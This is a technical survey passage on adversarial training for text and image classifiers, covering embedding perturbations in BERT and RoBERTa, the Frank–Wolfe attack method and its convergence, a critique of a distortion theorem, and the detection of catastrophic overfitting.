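- **Layer-wise learning rates.** The size of each update depends on the size of the weights in that layer.

ScaLA fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on four tasks 2.7 to 9.8 times as fast as ordinary small-batch fine-tuning on the same 32 GPUs. BERT's average score was 89.4 with either method. On the two tasks where Zhang and colleagues compared ScaLA with FreeLB, FreeLB reached similar accuracy but took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long.

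The speedup came from large batches and layer-wise learning rates, which alone made training 7.5 times as fast on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. But BERT's average score over the four tasks fell to 88.6. Adding the adversarial perturbations restored the average to 89.4 and reduced the speedup on MNLI to 6.7 times. Using random noise instead gave an average of only 88.7.

Much of the remaining efficiency came from delaying the perturbations. Perturbing the embeddings from the first epoch took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long and raised the average score by only 0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered text, so their results don't show whether one attack step with a delayed start is enough for robustness.

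### Generalisation and robustness

These experiments mix two aims, robustness and generalisation to new, unaltered texts. The two often conflict in image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 10 percentage points on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures after adversarial training. In BERT-type models, however, perturbing the embeddings usually maintains or improves accuracy on unaltered texts, so a higher GLUE score is not evidence that a model resists attacks.

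*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested both aims under the same rules. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News article or 10% in an IMDB review, and could choose from at most 50 substitutes per word. The altered text also had to stay above a fixed score for similarity to the original. Defences that needed synonyms used a different list from the attacker's.

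The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. BERT-Attack is a substitution attack that uses BERT to generate the replacement words. FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB, removes the bound on the perturbation and takes more steps.

| Training | AG News, unaltered | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
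| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT improved both kinds of accuracy, but about two-thirds or more of TextFooler's attacks still succeeded. On IMDB all three did better than ASCC, which trains inside the synonym hull. ASCC was at a disadvantage because its synonym list differed from the attacker's. When Li and colleagues gave it the attacker's list, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.2% to 39.0%.

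FreeLB++ did much better under TextFooler because its perturbations were larger. FreeLB usually limits a perturbation's length to about 0.01. In a separate test, raising this limit to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8% for FreeLB and from 21.8% to 45.2% for PGD. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by half a point or less. Removing the limit gave the same results as setting it to 1, because each step moves the perturbation by at most α, and a few small steps never reach a length of 1.

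The best number of steps also depended on the aim. Accuracy on unaltered text peaked at five steps for both methods, while robust accuracy peaked at ten for PGD and thirty for FreeLB++. A developer who tunes the attack for GLUE will probably choose one too weak to give much robustness. The stronger attack also takes more compute, because thirty steps require thirty backward passes per example instead of one. Yang and colleagues later replaced the multiple steps with one.

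The gain from FreeLB++ varies between models and test sets. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* that, on Yelp reviews, FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.5% to 8.8%, but raised RoBERTa's from 14.9% to 46.0%.

### Why perturbed embeddings may help accuracy more

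Altinisik and colleagues offer an explanation based on where the perturbed vectors end up. Real texts produce vectors in only part of a given layer's space. A perturbed vector that stays in this part resembles another ordinary example, so training on it should help generalisation. One that leaves it is unlike ordinary examples, and training on it should help robustness.

In the first layer of BERT and RoBERTa, the vectors of real texts spread over relatively many directions, so perturbed vectors tend to stay within the region that real texts occupy. In later layers the vectors of real texts spread over fewer directions, and more perturbations leave that region. Altinisik and colleagues found the reverse pattern in the image classifiers and chat-type models they measured. When they ran adversarial training at different layers of BERT, training at deeper layers gave higher accuracy under the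 TextFooler attack and about the same accuracy on unaltered text.

The SMAAT method therefore perturbs only the last layer, so the attack doesn't need a backward pass through the whole network. Training takes 25% to 33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training. On IMDB, BERT trained with SMAAT scored 92.2% on unaltered reviews and 77.9% under the TextFooler attack, compared with 45.3% under the same attack when trained with FreeLB++.

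### Cheaper defences and their tests

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) found much smaller gains from perturbing embeddings. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 6.6% after ordinary training, 8.7% after PGD, 8.6% after FreeLB and 10.7% after TAVAT. They used TextFooler's default settings, without the extra limits of the 2021 benchmark, and trained with only five attack steps. Both choices probably lowered the scores.

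They also timed the training of RoBERTa on this data. Compared with ordinary training, PGD took 6.3 times as long, TAVAT 4.2 times and FreeLB 2.6 times. The PGD figure is close to the six passes that five-step training requires. By the same count, FreeLB should take about five times as long as ordinary training, so its measured time is surprisingly low.

Temperature scaling, which needs no inner loop, did far better in these tests. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, here 10, during training. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks rose to 41.6%, and training RoBERTa took 1.1 times as long as usual.

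Some of this apparent robustness may not be real. TextFooler's search relies on changes in the model's confidence, so it can fail simply because the confidence barely changes. Wang and Lin cite earlier work that found this effect in models with badly miscalibrated confidence, and argue that temperature scaling corrects it. But they ran the attacks at default settings and didn't adapt them to the defence.

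The same doubt applies to the SMAAT result. Altinisik and colleagues froze every layer except the last, so an altered review produced the same internal vector as it had before training. The whole gain came from how the last layer turned that vector into scores, and TextFooler uses those scores to guide its search.

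## The Frank–Wolfe method as a way to compute attacks

PGD may step outside the allowed set and then has to return to the nearest point inside. The Frank–Wolfe method never leaves the set, because every step moves towards a point that is already allowed. Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published it in 1956 for quadratic programming, the optimisation of a quadratic function under linear constraints. It is also commonly called the conditional gradient method. The survey *Conditional Gradient Methods* (Braun, Carderera and colleagues, 2022) describes a quiet period of almost three decades that ended with a surge of new results around 2013.

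### The algorithm

An attack looks for the perturbation δ in the allowed set S that gives the highest loss. Starting from δ₀, usually no perturbation at all, the Frank–Wolfe method repeats three operations for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient g of the loss at x + δ_k.
2. Find the point s_k in S with the largest value of g · s. This is the best allowed point if the loss is linear, and the routine that finds it is the linear oracle.
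3. Move a fraction γ_k of the way there: δ_{k+1} = (1 − γ_k)·δ_k + γ_k·s_k.

The new perturbation lies on the line segment between two allowed points. A convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so if S is convex, the new perturbation is also allowed and needs no projection. Boxes and balls are convex.

The step size usually follows the rule γ_k = c/(c + k), where c is a constant. The standard choice is c = 2, which gives steps of 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. The first step is 1 for any c, so it replaces the starting perturbation with the oracle's point. After that, the perturbation is a weighted average of all the points the oracle has returned. The weights are equal if c = 1, and a larger c favours the later points. A program can instead search along the line for the best step size, but each trial takes another forward pass.

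### The oracle for three common bounds

For the usual bounds, a short formula replaces the search in step 2. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) lists the three formulas below. The last column evaluates them for g = (2, −3, 6) and ε = 0.7.

| Bound | Oracle's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate changes by at most ε | ε · sign(g) | (0.7, −0.7, 0.7) |
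| Euclidean length is at most ε | ε · g / ‖g‖ | (0.2, −0.3, 0.6) |
| Absolute changes add up to at most ε | ε, with the gradient's sign, at the steepest coordinate; zero elsewhere | (0, 0, 0.7) |

Under a per-coordinate bound, the oracle changes every coordinate by the maximum allowed. If the bound instead limits the total change across coordinates, the oracle puts all of it on the steepest coordinate, because that changes the linear approximation the most.

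If the attack starts from the unaltered input, its first step under a per-coordinate bound is ε · sign(g), which is FGSM. Under a Euclidean bound, the first step is the single-step perturbation that Miyato and colleagues applied to word embeddings.

The later steps differ from PGD's. Suppose the gradient at one coordinate is positive for two steps and negative at the third. With c = 2, the coordinate is at ε after the first two steps, and the third moves it halfway to −ε, to zero. A coordinate stays at the bound only if its gradient keeps the same sign, so the length of the perturbation indicates how much the gradient's signs changed during the attack.

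### How fast the method converges

The oracle also provides a measure of how much improvement is left. The Frank–Wolfe gap at δ is:

gap(δ) = max over s in S of g · (s − δ)

The Frank–Wolfe gap is the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts for a move all the way to the oracle's point. The program has already computed the gradient g and the oracle's point s, so the gap takes only one more dot product. If the loss is concave (it curves downwards everywhere), the highest loss in the set exceeds the current loss by at most the gap. A neural network's loss is not concave, so a gap of zero means only that no small move within the set raises the linear approximation, and a much stronger attack may exist elsewhere.

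Braun and colleagues prove a convergence rate for each case. Let L be a bound on how fast the gradient changes and D the greatest distance between two allowed points. For a concave loss, the attack's loss after k steps is within 2LD²/(k + 3) of the maximum, a rate similar to that of projected gradient methods. For any smooth loss, the smallest gap so far is at most a constant divided by √(k + 1), so halving this bound takes about four times as many steps. The proof for general losses covers step sizes chosen by a search or from an estimate of L, but not the c/(c + k) rule. A similar bound holds for steps of 1/√(k + 1).

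Convergence can be slow because the oracle tends to return extreme points. Braun and colleagues give the example of minimising x² between −1 and 1, starting from 1. The minimum is at zero, but the oracle can only return an endpoint. With c = 2, the method visits −1, 1/3, −1/3, 1/5 and −1/5, while searching for the best step size reaches zero in one step.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, tested the method on two image classifiers. Their attacks were targeted: the program chose a wrong label and lowered the loss for that label until the classifier gave it. They also added momentum, which means that the oracle receives a running average of the gradients instead of the latest one:

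m_k = β·m_{k−1} + (1 − β)·g_k, with β = 0.9

The experiments used 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with a per-coordinate bound of 0.3, and 250 photographs from ImageNet, with a bound of 0.05. The table gives averages for attacks with full access to the model. "Size" is the largest change to any input number. MI-FGSM is a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST steps | MNIST size | ImageNet success | ImageNet steps | ImageNet size |
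|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 0.300 | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 0.277 | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 4.0 | 0.279 | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 100% | 3.3 | 0.256 | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

The Frank–Wolfe attack needed about half as many steps as PGD, but momentum probably explains most of the difference. MI-FGSM also uses momentum, and on ImageNet it needed only 0.2 more steps than Frank–Wolfe.

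Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller perturbations to the update rule, which pulls δ back towards zero at every step. On ImageNet, the step size almost completely explains the result. With the constant γ of 0.1 that they chose after tuning, no input value can change by more than 0.05 × (1 − 0.9^k) in k steps, which is 0.020 for the average of 4.8 steps. The measured size was 0.019. PGD moved by 0.03 per step, so it could reach the 0.05 bound in two steps. Even the shortest PGD step they tried, 0.01, was twice as long as Frank–Wolfe's first step of 0.005. PGD with equally short steps might also have produced small perturbations. In adversarial training, a small perturbation is no advantage in itself, because the inner loop is meant to maximize the loss within the bound.

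Chen and colleagues also prove a 1/√T convergence rate for the version with momentum, where T is the number of steps. The proof assumes a smooth loss, which they acknowledge networks don't have in general. The bound on the gap contains the factor √((3 − β)/(1 − β)), which is about 1.7 without momentum and 4.6 with β = 0.9. Momentum therefore weakens the guarantee, and the theorem cannot explain why the attacks were fast.

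In further experiments, the attacker could see only the model's output scores. To estimate the gradient, the program moved the image a short distance in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compared the two losses, and averaged the results over 25 directions. On ImageNet, with a limit of 50,000 queries per image, the better Frank–Wolfe version succeeded in 98.4% of attempts and used 15,099 queries and 51 seconds on average. A PGD attack with estimated gradients succeeded in 88.0%, with averages of 26,303 queries and 85 seconds. Both took just over three milliseconds per query, so Frank–Wolfe was faster because it needed fewer queries. Leaving out the projection made no visible difference to the time per query.

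### The 2025 comparison of variants

Korotkova and Katrutsa compared PGD with several forms of the Frank–Wolfe method under a bound on the sum of absolute changes. One variant adds momentum, and another, the away-step method, keeps a list of the corners of the allowed region that make up the current perturbation and can reduce the weight of a bad one.

The table shows results for ResNet-56, a convolutional network, on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Accuracy before the attack was 94.37%, and the changes could add up to 64/255 of the brightness range.

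| Attack | Steps | Accuracy under attack | Numbers changed, of 3,072 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 94.26% | 2,937 | 162 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 1 | 92.88% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| PGD | 10 | 94.19% | 2,957 | 1,305 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 10 | 92.08% | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| Frank–Wolfe with momentum | 10 | 92.13% | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| Away-step Frank–Wolfe | 10 | 92.10% | 2.8 | 3,895 |

Frank–Wolfe did more damage than PGD because it concentrated the change on two or three pixel values. PGD spread the same total change over almost the whole image, so each value moved by an average of at most a fiftieth of one brightness level. A version of PGD that moved only the steepest coordinates would be a fairer comparison. All these attacks were weak because the whole budget is only enough to move one pixel value by a quarter of its range. FGSM reduced accuracy to 20.9% with the same ε, but its bound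 let every value move that far.

The more advanced variants brought no clear gain. The away-step method reached almost the same accuracy as the original algorithm and took about 300 times as long, partly because the program had to attack one image at a time.

The times also don't show that projection is slow. In the same experiment, FGSM took 154 milliseconds per image, about 120 times as long as one Frank–Wolfe step. Both attacks run one forward and one backward pass, and FGSM needs no projection, so the difference must come largely from how the programs ran. On a vision transformer, a larger model, five steps of PGD took 2.09 seconds, only slightly longer than the 1.94 seconds for five steps of Frank–Wolfe. These attacks also had little effect on accuracy, which fell from 97.28% to 97.21% under Frank–Wolfe and did not change under PGD. The paper reports 92.08% after ten steps of Frank–Wolfe,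 but all the accuracies in that row are identical to those for ResNet-56, which suggests a copying error.

### When avoiding projection saves time

Projection takes little computation under the two most common bounds, because the program only clips each number or rescales the vector. The vision transformer takes 150,528 input numbers and has about 86 million weights, so even if a forward pass used each weight only once, it would take more than 500 times as many operations as clipping. A Frank–Wolfe step and a PGD step therefore take practically the same time under these bounds, and Frank–Wolfe can speed up training only if it needs fewer steps.

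There is no simple formula for projecting onto the set with a bounded sum of absolute changes, but specialised procedures exist, and the times for the vision transformer suggest that they add little computing time. Embedding attacks on text often have no projection for Frank–Wolfe to avoid. Yang and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind drop the projection and take several gradient steps.

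The saving can be large when the allowed set has more structure. One example from Braun and colleagues is a set of matrices with a limit on the sum of their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions. Projection requires all the singular values, while the oracle needs only the largest and its directions. Another example is the set of possible flows through a network with n links. Projection takes time proportional to n⁴ log n, while the oracle's time grows only slightly faster than n².

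In language processing, *On graph-based reentrancy-free semantic parsing* (2023) uses the Frank–Wolfe method to turn sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning, because the method avoids a projection onto the set of possible structures that takes a lot of computation.

### A Frank–Wolfe step on text

No published experiment appears to have used the Frank–Wolfe method by name to attack text, so what follows is a mathematical derivation, not a reported result.

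Take the synonym hull from ASCC, in which each position in a text can hold any weighted average of the allowed words' embeddings. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, and v₁ to v_T the embeddings of the allowed words. For a mixture with weights w₁ to w_T, the linear approximation gives:

g · (w₁v₁ + … + w_Tv_T) = w₁(g · v₁) + … + w_T(g · v_T)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of T scores, one for each word, and an average cannot exceed the highest score. The maximum is therefore at a single word, so the oracle returns a real synonym. HotFlip's estimate differs only in subtracting the current word's score, which is the same for every candidate, so both methods choose the same word.

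The loss depends on all positions together, but its linear approximation is a sum with one term for each position. The oracle can therefore choose each word separately, and its choices form a complete text. If an attack may change at most m words, the oracle makes the m swaps with the highest positive scores. As a shortcut in training, Ebrahimi and colleagues made all the best character swaps after one backward pass. This is in effect one full Frank–Wolfe step, the counterpart of FGSM for text.

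The same argument works for mixtures of all the tokens in a model's vocabulary. The oracle then returns the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with g, which is again the token HotFlip chooses. Without a synonym list, however, that token can have a very different meaning from the original.

A Frank–Wolfe attack would fit ASCC's training well. Dong and colleagues rejected projection onto the hull because the program would have to find the hull's corners again whenever training changed the embeddings. The Frank–Wolfe oracle needs only the gradient's dot products with the current embeddings. With the c/(c + k) step-size rule, the attack produces the same sequence of points whether it works on the weights or directly on the embeddings. But ASCC already avoids projection through its exponential formula, so a Frank–Wolfe attack would take about the same time per step.

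### Why partial steps need rounding

A made-up example in two dimensions shows the difficulty with taking several steps. Suppose a sentence contains the word "hard", whose embedding is (0, 0). The allowed replacements are "tough" at (0, 2) and "challenging" at (2, 0). Let the loss at a point (a, b) be 3a + 2b − a² − b². The loss is then 0 for both "hard" and "tough", and 2 for "challenging".

1. At "hard" the gradient is (3, 2). The scores are 0 for "hard", 4 for "tough" and 6 for "challenging", so the oracle returns "challenging". The first step has γ = 1 and lands on that word, and the loss rises from 0 to 2.
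2. At "challenging" the gradient is (−1, 2). The scores are now 0 for "hard", 4 for "tough" and −2 for "challenging", so the oracle returns "tough". With c = 2 the step size is 2/3, and the attack moves to (0.67, 1.33), where the loss is 2.44.

The new point is one-third "challenging" and two-thirds "tough", a mixture that is not itself a word. To produce real text, the attack has to round it to the nearest word, "tough", which has a loss of 0. The second step made the continuous attack stronger, but the rounded attack is no better than the original sentence.

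Full steps would avoid the mixture, but at "tough" the gradient is (3, −2) and the oracle returns "challenging" again, so the attack would alternate between the two words forever. A program could keep the text with the highest loss so far. Each step already computes the loss at its starting point, so this would take only one extra pass, to check the final text.

The rounding problem also occurs in gradient attacks that don't use Frank–Wolfe. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (2023) describes earlier attacks that optimise mixtures of tokens and then round the whole text at once, which causes a considerable gap between the loss on the mixtures and the loss on the rounded text. The paper's own attack, MANGO, rounds in several stages and adjusts the remaining mixtures to compensate. MANGO was more effective than the other attacks in the paper's tests.

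Adversarial training doesn't have to round mixtures to real words, since a model can learn from the mixtures themselves, as it does in ASCC. But it still has to control how far they are from real words. After k Frank–Wolfe steps, each position combines at most k words, while ASCC's formula gives every synonym some weight and relies on an entropy penalty to concentrate it. Dong and colleagues found that the best strength for this penalty depended on the attack. Raising it from 10 to 15 increased a CNN's accuracy on IMDB from 75.7% to 78.3% under PWWS but reduced it from 78.2% to 76.1% under the genetic attack. In a Frank–Wolfe attack, the constant c could play a similar role, because a larger c puts more of the weight on the words the oracle chose most recently.

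## What the length of a Frank–Wolfe perturbation says about wasted steps

Under a per-coordinate bound, a Frank–Wolfe perturbation is shorter if the gradient's signs changed during the attack. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, used this length to judge whether an attack needed all its steps. The reasoning is exact for two steps, but for longer attacks their theorem contains an error, and the corrected version guarantees little.

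### How sign changes shorten the perturbation

Distortion is the Euclidean length of a perturbation divided by ε√d, the distance from the centre of the box to a corner. It is 0 at the centre and 1 at a corner.

Let s_l be the list of the gradient's signs at step l, with every entry +1 or −1. The oracle's point at that step is the corner ε·s_l, and the perturbation after K steps is a weighted average of these corners:

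δ_K = ε · (α₀s₀ + α₁s₁ + … + α_{K−1}s_{K−1})

The weights α add up to 1. With the standard step sizes (c = 2), they are proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on, so in a ten-step attack the first step's signs have weight 1/55 and the last step's have 10/55.

Theorem 1 of the paper follows in three steps:

1. The squared length of δ_K is ε² times the sum of α_lα_j(s_l · s_j) over all pairs of steps l and j.
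2. In the dot product s_l · s_j, a coordinate counts +1 if its sign is the same at both steps and −1 if it is different. The total is d·cos β_lj, where β_lj is the angle between the two lists of signs.
3. Because the weights add up to 1, so do all their products α_lα_j. Writing each cosine as 1 − (1 − cos β_lj) and dividing by ε²d gives the result:

distortion² = 1 − 2 · [sum over pairs l < j of α_lα_j(1 − cos β_lj)]

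No term in the sum can be negative, and a term is zero only if the signs at the two steps are identical. A distortion of exactly 1 therefore means that no sign changed during the attack, so the perturbation is the same as FGSM's and every step after the first was wasted.

A two-step attack with c = 2 has weights 1/3 and 2/3. If the input has four coordinates, and the gradient is positive in every coordinate at the first step but negative in the last at the second, the perturbation is ε(1, 1, 1, −1/3). Its length is 1.76ε and the corner's is 2ε, so the distortion is 0.88. The theorem gives the same number. The cosine is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the squared distortion is 1 − 2 · (2/9) · 0.5 = 7/9, and its square root is 0.88.

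With two steps, the distortion depends only on p, the share of signs that change between them. For c = 2, it is √(1 − 8p/9). The distance between the two-step and one-step attacks, also divided by ε√d, is (4/3)√p.

| Signs that change | Distortion of the two-step attack | Distance from the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 25% | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
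| 50% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The same derivation works for a Euclidean bound, which is common in attacks on word embeddings. The cosines then compare the gradients themselves instead of their signs, and the perturbation's length divided by ε replaces distortion.

### Why the length of a PGD perturbation is less informative

The length of a PGD perturbation depends heavily on the step size. A step of 2ε or longer moves every coordinate to the bound, wherever it started. In the four-coordinate example, an attack with such steps would end at ε(1, 1, 1, −1), with a distortion of 1 despite the sign change. Two steps of ε/4 from the centre would give a distortion of only 0.5, even with no sign changes. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts make the point about long steps and conclude that the connection between distortion and robustness does not exist for PGD.

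The one exception is PGD that starts from the centre and takes K steps of ε/K. It never goes beyond the bound, so the projection has no effect. The perturbation is then a plain average of the signs, and Theorem 1 holds with equal weights. PGD steps are usually longer (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use 2.5ε/K), and clipping coordinates at the bound then hides some of the sign changes. But a program can always compare the signs directly for any attack, including one on BERT's embeddings.

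### The claim about wasted steps

Theorem 2 concerns attacks with high distortion. Suppose that the distortion after K steps is at least √(1 − η), so that η is small when the distortion is close to 1. Let k₀ be the number of an earlier step. The theorem then limits how far the attack can have moved since that step:

distance between δ_K and δ_{k₀}, divided by ε√d ≤ C · √η

The constant C depends on K, k₀ and the weights. For the one-step attack (k₀ = 1), the paper gives C = √(K − 1).

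Theorem 3 applies this to training, assuming that the gradient used to update the model changes at a rate of at most L with respect to the perturbation. If the average distortion over a batch is at least √(1 − η), replacing the K-step attacks with the k₀-step attacks changes the update by at most L · C · √η · ε√d.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts conclude that "multi-step attacks with high distortion are inefficient", and that a model can benefit from training with more steps when attacks on it have low distortion. Their adaptive training algorithm chooses the number of steps based on the distortion of a two-step attack.

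### Checking the bound

The four-coordinate example contradicts Theorem 2. With K = 2 and η = 2/9, the printed constant is 1 and the bound is √(2/9), or about 0.47. The one-step attack is ε(1, 1, 1, 1), and the two-step attack is 4ε/3 away from it. That distance divided by ε√d, which is 2ε here, is about 0.67 and so exceeds the bound.

The proof uses the ordering of the weights the wrong way round. At one point it replaces α_l² with α₀α_l and treats the result as an upper limit, which is valid only if no later weight exceeds the first. For c > 1 the first weight is the smallest, as the paper itself proves earlier. The printed constant is correct for c = 1, where all the weights are equal. A factor for the ratio of the last weight to the first repairs it:

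C = √((K − 1) · α_last/α_first)

In the example the ratio is 2, and the repaired bound is √2 · √(2/9) = 0.67, exactly the true distance.

The repaired bound is of little use for longer attacks. With ten steps and c = 2, the ratio is 10, so C is √90, or about 9.5. A distortion of 0.9 gives η = 0.19, and the bound is about 4.1. Two allowed points can be at most 2 apart in these units, the distance between opposite corners of the box, so the bound rules out nothing. A tighter argument gives C = √((1 − α_first)/α_first), which lowers the bound to 3.2, still above 2.

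No proof can improve on that tighter constant, because a long attack can have high distortion and still end far from its first step. The first signs have so little weight in a ten-step attack that an early change barely shortens the perturbation. Suppose every sign flips after the first step and then stays the same. After ten steps, each coordinate is 1/55 − 54/55, or about −0.96, times its value after the first step. The distortion is 0.96, but the attack has moved a distance of 1.96, almost to the opposite corner. If only a quarter of the signs flip this way, the distortion is 0.99 and the distance is still 0.98.

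The paper's constant for later steps, k₀ > 1, has a valid proof but is just as loose. At a distortion of 0.9, it allows the perturbations after nine and ten steps to be up to 3.2 apart. The step-size rule alone limits that distance to 0.36, because the tenth step moves the perturbation 2/11 of the way to a corner.

The theorems therefore support the direction of the claim, since every version of the bound shrinks to zero as the distortion approaches 1, but they don't give a usable guarantee at a distortion such as 0.9. Theorem 3 has the same weakness and also depends on L, which nobody knows for a real network. Many networks have no finite L, because their gradients jump at some inputs. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts defend the assumption that L is finite by citing work on very large networks and on batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values.

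The two-step check is more reliable because, with two steps, the distortion determines exactly how far the second step moved the attack. It doesn't show where a third or tenth step would lead.

Distance is also an imperfect guide to the loss. Distortion counts every sign change equally, even where the gradient is close to zero and a change hardly matters. The Frank–Wolfe gap accounts for this. After one full step, it equals 2ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values at the coordinates whose signs have changed, and computing it requires the same two gradients as the distortion. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts mention an earlier method that used a Frank–Wolfe convergence criterion to set the number of PGD steps for each input, but that work did not report faster training.

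### Distortion in robust and ordinary models

The experimental evidence is stronger than the bound. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20-step Frank–Wolfe attacks with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 classifiers of three architectures. They trained each architecture once in the ordinary way and once on ten-step PGD attacks. The attacks on the PGD-trained models had nearly maximal distortion, much more than the attacks on the ordinary models. For comparison, if the signs were random at every step, a 20-step attack with c = 2 would have a distortion of about 0.26.

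In both ordinary and robust models, the coordinate that changed most was close to the bound, but on the ordinary models many other coordinates stayed well inside it. The update rule was the same for all the models, so it can't by itself explain the short perturbations that Chen and colleagues found on ordinary classifiers. The gradient's signs are more stable around a robust model's inputs, as one would expect if adversarial training makes the loss more nearly linear there.

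### Catastrophic overfitting

Distortion also falls during catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure of one-step adversarial training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training data, and shows that attacks other than FGSM can cause it.

In a typical case from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on FGSM attacks against CIFAR-10 pictures. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM's single step had been almost as good as PGD's several.

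After the collapse, the model resists attacks of the size used in training but not smaller ones in the same direction. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed model, trained with attacks of size 8/255, against FGSM attacks of different sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The loss had become strongly curved between the original image and the training attack, and a multi-step attack can find the weak region between them.

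Researchers still disagree about the cause of the failure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that greatly amplified small amounts of noise, and setting it to zero largely restored the network's local linearity. They couldn't find such a filter in deeper networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes the failure to gradient concentration, where a few coordinates account for most of the gradient.

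*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) looks for the cause in the model's weights. It compares the weights during the collapse with a running average of earlier weights, which was still robust. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, so training has almost no tendency to reverse the drift.

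### Distortion as a warning signal

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a model on FGSM attacks for 30 epochs and measured the distortion of ten-step Frank–Wolfe attacks on it. The distortion fell when the model's accuracy under PGD collapsed. In a model trained on ten-step Frank–Wolfe attacks, the distortion stayed high throughout training.

A two-step attack was enough to detect the failure. On 1,000 validation images, distortion was high at epoch 15, when the model was most robust. It began to fall around epoch 23, and after the collapse most values were low. In the collapsed models, more than 30% of the signs changed between the two steps, compared with as few as 10% in more robust models. With c = 2, sign changes of 30% and 10% correspond to distortions of 0.86 and 0.95.

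The two-step attack fooled the model only 16% of the time, so its success rate alone would have made the model look more robust than it was. Pan found the same problem with PGD. Accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step attack, but a ten-step attack broke the model. A weak attack may fail against a collapsed model, but its gradients can still reveal the curvature.

### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already used a more direct measure, gradient alignment. It is the average cosine between the gradient at an input x and the gradient at a random point x + η inside the box:

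gradient alignment = average of cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + η)

The value is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the box and close to zero if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. In their FGSM run, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and accuracy under PGD fell at the same time.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts compared gradient alignment and distortion on 1,024 images during a collapse, and both signals separated the collapsed model from the healthy one. As the model failed, the alignment scores spread out, while the distribution of distortion scores peaked at gradually lower values. They concede that gradient alignment "may be slightly clearer". They compared only the distributions of the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how often either signal would raise a false alarm or miss a collapse.

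Gradient alignment uses a random direction, while two-step distortion compares the original input with the FGSM attack, where the loss tends to curve more strongly. Two-step distortion also ignores the sizes of the gradient's components. Teymourian and colleagues introduced PertAlign, which combines features of both measures by taking the cosine between the full gradients at the start of the attack and at the attacked input. Like Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, they conclude that a single step could approximate a multi-step attack when the gradients at successive steps agree.

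PertAlign takes almost no extra computation. One-step training already runs a backward pass on the attacked input to update the weights, and extending that pass by one layer gives the second gradient. The same extension would give the two-step distortion during FGSM training, since computing it requires only the signs of the gradient at the FGSM attack.

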